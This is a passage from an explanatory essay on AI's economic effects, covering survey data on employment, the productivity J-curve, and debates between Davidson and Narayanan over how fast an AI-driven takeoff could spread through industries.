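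In answers to the Census Bureau from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of American firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and the rest were almost evenly split between increases and decreases (Tabarrok (2026), *AI and Employment*). Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that labour productivity was higher where more European firms had adopted AI. But productive firms also tend to adopt new technology earlier, so the link doesn't show how much of the difference AI caused.

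Weak productivity figures are common early in the spread of a major technology. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain part of this pattern with what they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of goods a year, then assigns ten employees to redesign its work around AI. If sales fall to $9 million, measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The new way of working may be worth $1 million, but statisticians don't count most assets of this kind. When sales later rise to $11 million, productivity appears to jump, although some of the gain is a return on the earlier work. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, like the letter J. After adjusting for uncounted assets related to computers and software, the economists estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official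 level.

The J-curve explains how a useful technology can look useless for years. It can't show that AI is such a technology, because one that never became useful would also begin with spending and no visible gain. Executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week don't seem to be in the middle of an expensive reorganisation, so most firms may not have reached the bottom of the curve yet.

### A takeoff with few outside users

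Slow adoption would rule out a takeoff inside a laboratory only if the laboratory needed its AI to be widely used in order to improve it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it does, and they write that their argument about slow economic effects holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". They doubt that progress will speed up that much, but for other reasons. For example, they cite a study of more than a billion citations which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. A million automated researchers could make this problem worse, though a company could order some of them to work on unpopular ideas.

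Events at Anthropic show that AI progress can speed up while adoption is still low. At most a quarter of American firms used AI in the year when, by METR's estimate, the pace of progress there doubled. Outside users may still be necessary, since their payments, and investors' hopes of more, helped pay for Anthropic's chips.

The production claim depends more on adoption, but mainly in a few industries. Epoch AI's essay argues that AI could speed up the supply of chips only if chipmakers, their suppliers, and probably many other firms used it widely. Even so, chip factories could adopt AI long before schools and restaurants did. The output claim needs the widest adoption, because industries that AI doesn't improve limit total output. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that even after a rapid explosion, companies would have to redesign their work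 and governments would have to develop expertise.

Davidson guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in that occupation to learn from. Many firms would refuse to share such data for fear of helping their competitors, but Davidson suggests that an AI company could train a separate system for each firm. Once one firm in an industry had automated its work, the others would find it hard not to do the same. He admits that employees might resist and that firms might be slow.

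Narayanan expects the same change to take a couple of decades. He points out that electricity disappointed factory owners when they used it as a drop-in replacement for steam, and he thinks AI agents also disappoint as drop-in replacements for workers. Recordings would teach AI how people do their jobs now. In 1890, nobody could have recorded a factory organised around small electric motors, because hardly any such factories existed.

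Unlike electric motors, AI systems that were better than any human manager could propose new ways of organising a firm, and new firms could adopt these methods without having to convert an old business. These firms would still need customers, permits and equipment, and time to discover which arrangements worked. AI's help could shorten Narayanan's timeline of decades considerably, but Davidson's timeline of one year leaves very little time for setbacks.
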